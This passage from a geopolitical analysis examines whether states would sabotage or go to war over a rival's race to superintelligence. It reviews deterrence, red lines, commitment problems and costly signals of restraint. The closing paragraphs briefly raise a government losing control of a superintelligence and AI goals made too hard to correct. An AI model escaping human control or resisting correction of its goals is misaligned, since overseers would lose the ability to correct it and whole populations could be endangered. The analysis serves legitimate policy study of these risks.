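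Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to continue. The government would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods of development to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all negotiation, other states would also learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that the threat alone would prevent a race.

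Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.

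Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without people. This is better than a vague threshold such as "AGI", but it may be hard to see from outside. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly while people do the rest at the old speed. Research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Most of the danger comes as AI takes over the last few percent of the work, when a laboratory may look much the same to a foreign spy as before.

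Analysts disagree about how much time a rival would then have. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks the final acceleration might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken the grid down with a cyberattack. But everyone would notice a grid failure, and a vague threat is harder to apply to something a state can do in secret.

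Sabotage also works as a deterrent only if AI projects have the right level of security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they would need enough protection to keep their technology from criminals and terrorists, but not so much that foreign governments couldn't follow their progress and disrupt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Strengthening security could also be dangerous in itself. If a rival learned that the United States would finish moving its data centres underground in two years, it would know it had only that long to attack them.

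Even a successful attack might not achieve much. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. A finished model is a set of files, so its owner can keep copies. Iran's enriched uranium survived bombing because it was underground, and a model would be far easier to hide. Its owner would still need many chips to run it at scale, however.

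Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, however, thinks computing power is still very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. Both could be right, because delaying the most advanced project might require disrupting only a few sites, while ending a country's AI programme would require destroying most of the targets.

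A delay also matters more in the AI race than it did against Iraq or Iran. Israel could only postpone an Iraqi bomb, but a state a few months behind in AI could catch up if it delayed its rival by that long. The rival could respond with its own sabotage, though, and each round would give both sides another chance to misjudge how much the other would tolerate.

Wildeford and Delaney think the fear of escalation might deter the saboteur instead. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of starting a nuclear war. Washington could encourage that view by promising severe retaliation. But if China had also promised to attack, each government would be counting on the other to back down.

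### Is the fear of AI dominance overstated?

Rivals would have little to gain from any of this if AI would not give its owner such power. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) argues that war limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve.

One limit is that enemies learn to be unpredictable. If a defender chooses at random which of two equally good routes to guard, even the cleverest attacker will meet the defences half the time. Weisiger's example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. If the Allies had understood the German plan sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. AGI might have identified that plan as the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects military AI to have blind spots that enemies would exploit, although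 developers could presumably fix many of these over time.

Faster decisions would help too, but weapons would still have to survive on the battlefield. In Ukraine, both sides answered each new use of drones with jamming or nets. An army run by AGI would lose equipment quickly and could advance only as fast as factories replaced it. Even if it won battles, it might not gain political control. The United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan and still could not establish the governments it wanted.

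The most important limit Weisiger identifies is nuclear deterrence. Like Fearon, he expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring attack, even if AI becomes very good at hacking. If leaders agree with him, they should see little reason for preventive war. He expects trouble only if they believe exaggerated claims about what AI will do.

This exception is larger than it sounds. In 1914 most of Europe's generals wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage, and their governments acted on that belief. Scepticism about AGI can also go together with preparation for an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength. Yet it also recommends that Washington run a simulated crisis to work out when and how it might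 intervene against a Chinese AGI project.

Mazarr thinks a slow and uneven arrival of superintelligence would calm leaders on both sides, because no single moment would look like their last chance. He says that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not currently expect a sudden strategic defeat, and consider using AI across the economy as important as having the best model. If these accounts are right, China, the state most writers expect to attack, does not yet have the fear that would make it do so.

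### Would an intelligence explosion change this?

China might see things differently if American AI began to improve itself very quickly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing to superintelligence may be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. They doubt that rivals would normally start a preventive war over AI, because leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and cyberattacks may not stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless.

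They make an exception for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better ones in an ever faster cycle. They think a state that could see a rival's AI doing this might risk nuclear war rather than accept the rival's dominance. They cite Copeland and the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent.

Suppose Chinese leaders value the present balance at 1, American domination at 0 and nuclear war at −4. In ordinary times, they put the chance of American domination at 30 percent if they do nothing and 10 percent if they turn to sabotage. Sabotage is worthwhile only if its risk of nuclear war is below about 4 percent. If an intelligence explosion raises the chance of domination to 90 percent, and sabotage could still cut it to 10 percent, they should accept a risk of up to about 16 percent. But sabotage may be less effective so late. If it could cut the chance only to 60 percent, the most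 they should accept is about 7 percent.

The Cuban missile crisis supports the argument only partly. Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war but chose not to bomb the missile sites, even though he had photographs of them. Chinese leaders would have to infer an intelligence explosion from much less direct evidence, and by the time it was obvious, they might have little time left to act.

Rendall and his co-authors also describe how AI could lead to war without anyone planning a preventive war. If AI takes over more military decisions, leaders have less time to think in a crisis. Fear of a disarming strike could also make them quick to shoot, even if no such strike is possible. A dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories would then be more likely to become a war. In that case, fear of falling behind in AI would be one cause among several, as Levy would expect.

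### Why is it hard to make a deal?

A war or a campaign of sabotage would harm both countries so much that they should prefer almost any reasonable settlement. Fearon's two explanations for why states fight anyway both apply to AI.

Hidden information is a problem because outsiders can count data centres much more easily than they can judge what the models inside can do. Rendall and his co-authors add that a secret cyberattack might have compromised one side's forces without that side knowing. Each government could then enter a crisis expecting to win. Like Japan in 1904, an AI laboratory could not prove its strength without revealing some of its secrets.

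The commitment problem is worse, and it applies to any offer like Aschenbrenner's to share the benefits of superintelligence with China. Countries normally keep such promises partly because others can punish them for cheating. Delaney argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer face such pressures, so it is difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards.

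However, he also gives a reason why the United States might keep its word. With a decisive strategic advantage, it would almost certainly win a confrontation with China, but it might still suffer serious harm. Any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons would put American cities at risk, and a conflict would disrupt trade and draw resources away from a rapidly growing economy. The United States might therefore choose not to dominate China even if it could. This could reassure Chinese leaders somewhat, but they would be relying on an American calculation that might change.

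A deal that limited the shift in power would be more reliable. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also agree to slow its own in exchange for an American slowdown. Neither country would then have to trust a dominant rival, though each would have to verify that the other was not racing in secret.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it acted, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it would restrain the United States, and about a 17 percent chance that China would act and the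 United States would not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are roughly right, China could not try to restrain the United States this way without a serious risk of escalation.

### Could the leader show that it would hold back?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could lower that risk by convincing rivals that it would not trample them. This would be easier if rivals were already unsure of the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then trample China. The overall risk of being trampled is 12.5 percent. If an American promise of restraint cut the last chance to 20 percent, the overall risk would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to make an attack unattractive. The promise may not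 have to hold forever if China expects to catch up eventually.

Patell and Guest compare five ways to make such a promise believable. Four are costly signals, which are actions that an insincere state would be less willing to take, or that would leave a state worse off if it later changed course.

| Method | Example | Why a rival may not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
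| Sunk costs | Paying a price now, whatever happens later | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment costs | Paying a continuing price, whatever happens later | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible costs | Depositing assets that the state recovers if it shows restraint | The gains from domination may exceed the deposit |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Building AI that cannot or will not help to trample others | Outsiders can hardly verify it |

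Sunk costs are an especially poor way to reassure a rival here. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 1 to any American government, and the chance to dominate others later is worth another 3 to an aggressive one. Both kinds of government would give up something worth less than 1 to reassure China. Only the aggressive one would give up something worth between 1 and 4, so a very large sacrifice could be a sign that the government is aggressive.

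Reducible costs are more promising, because the state loses its deposit only if it breaks its promise. But Patell and Guest warn that economic growth from AI could make a deposit that is large today small relative to the economy. A deposit worth 5 percent of the American economy would be worth only half a percent if that economy grew tenfold. They call this the power shift problem.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's aims may change. A sincere president may leave office or come to want more once domination seems easy. Jagow had the same worry about Russia in 1914. Regular diplomacy can help by showing whether American aims are changing, but private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little.

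One nearer-term measure Patell and Guest suggest is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. This would be a modest signal, since an American developer could rewrite the document. Chinese leaders might treat the behaviour of these systems as evidence of what Washington intends, even though companies build them. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

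A foreclosure guarantee would go further by making trampling impossible. It would have to cover every powerful American system, including any that China didn't know about, and every later system those systems helped to build. It might also have to stop AI from contributing to ordinary research that could lead to new weapons. Developers still can't make AI refuse requests reliably, so even a guarantee made in good faith might fail.

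Hendrycks and Khoja think states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest accept that no measure would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would be both dominant and hostile, but they argue that several measures together might be enough for a government that was less sure.

But these measures address only the fear of what the United States would do with its AI. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, even American allies would have reason for alarm if the United States might lose control of a superintelligence, and its goodwill would not reassure them. A foreclosure guarantee could make that danger worse. To ensure that no later government could remove the guarantee, developers would have to make the AI's goals very hard to change, and might then be unable to correct them if they turned out to be wrong.
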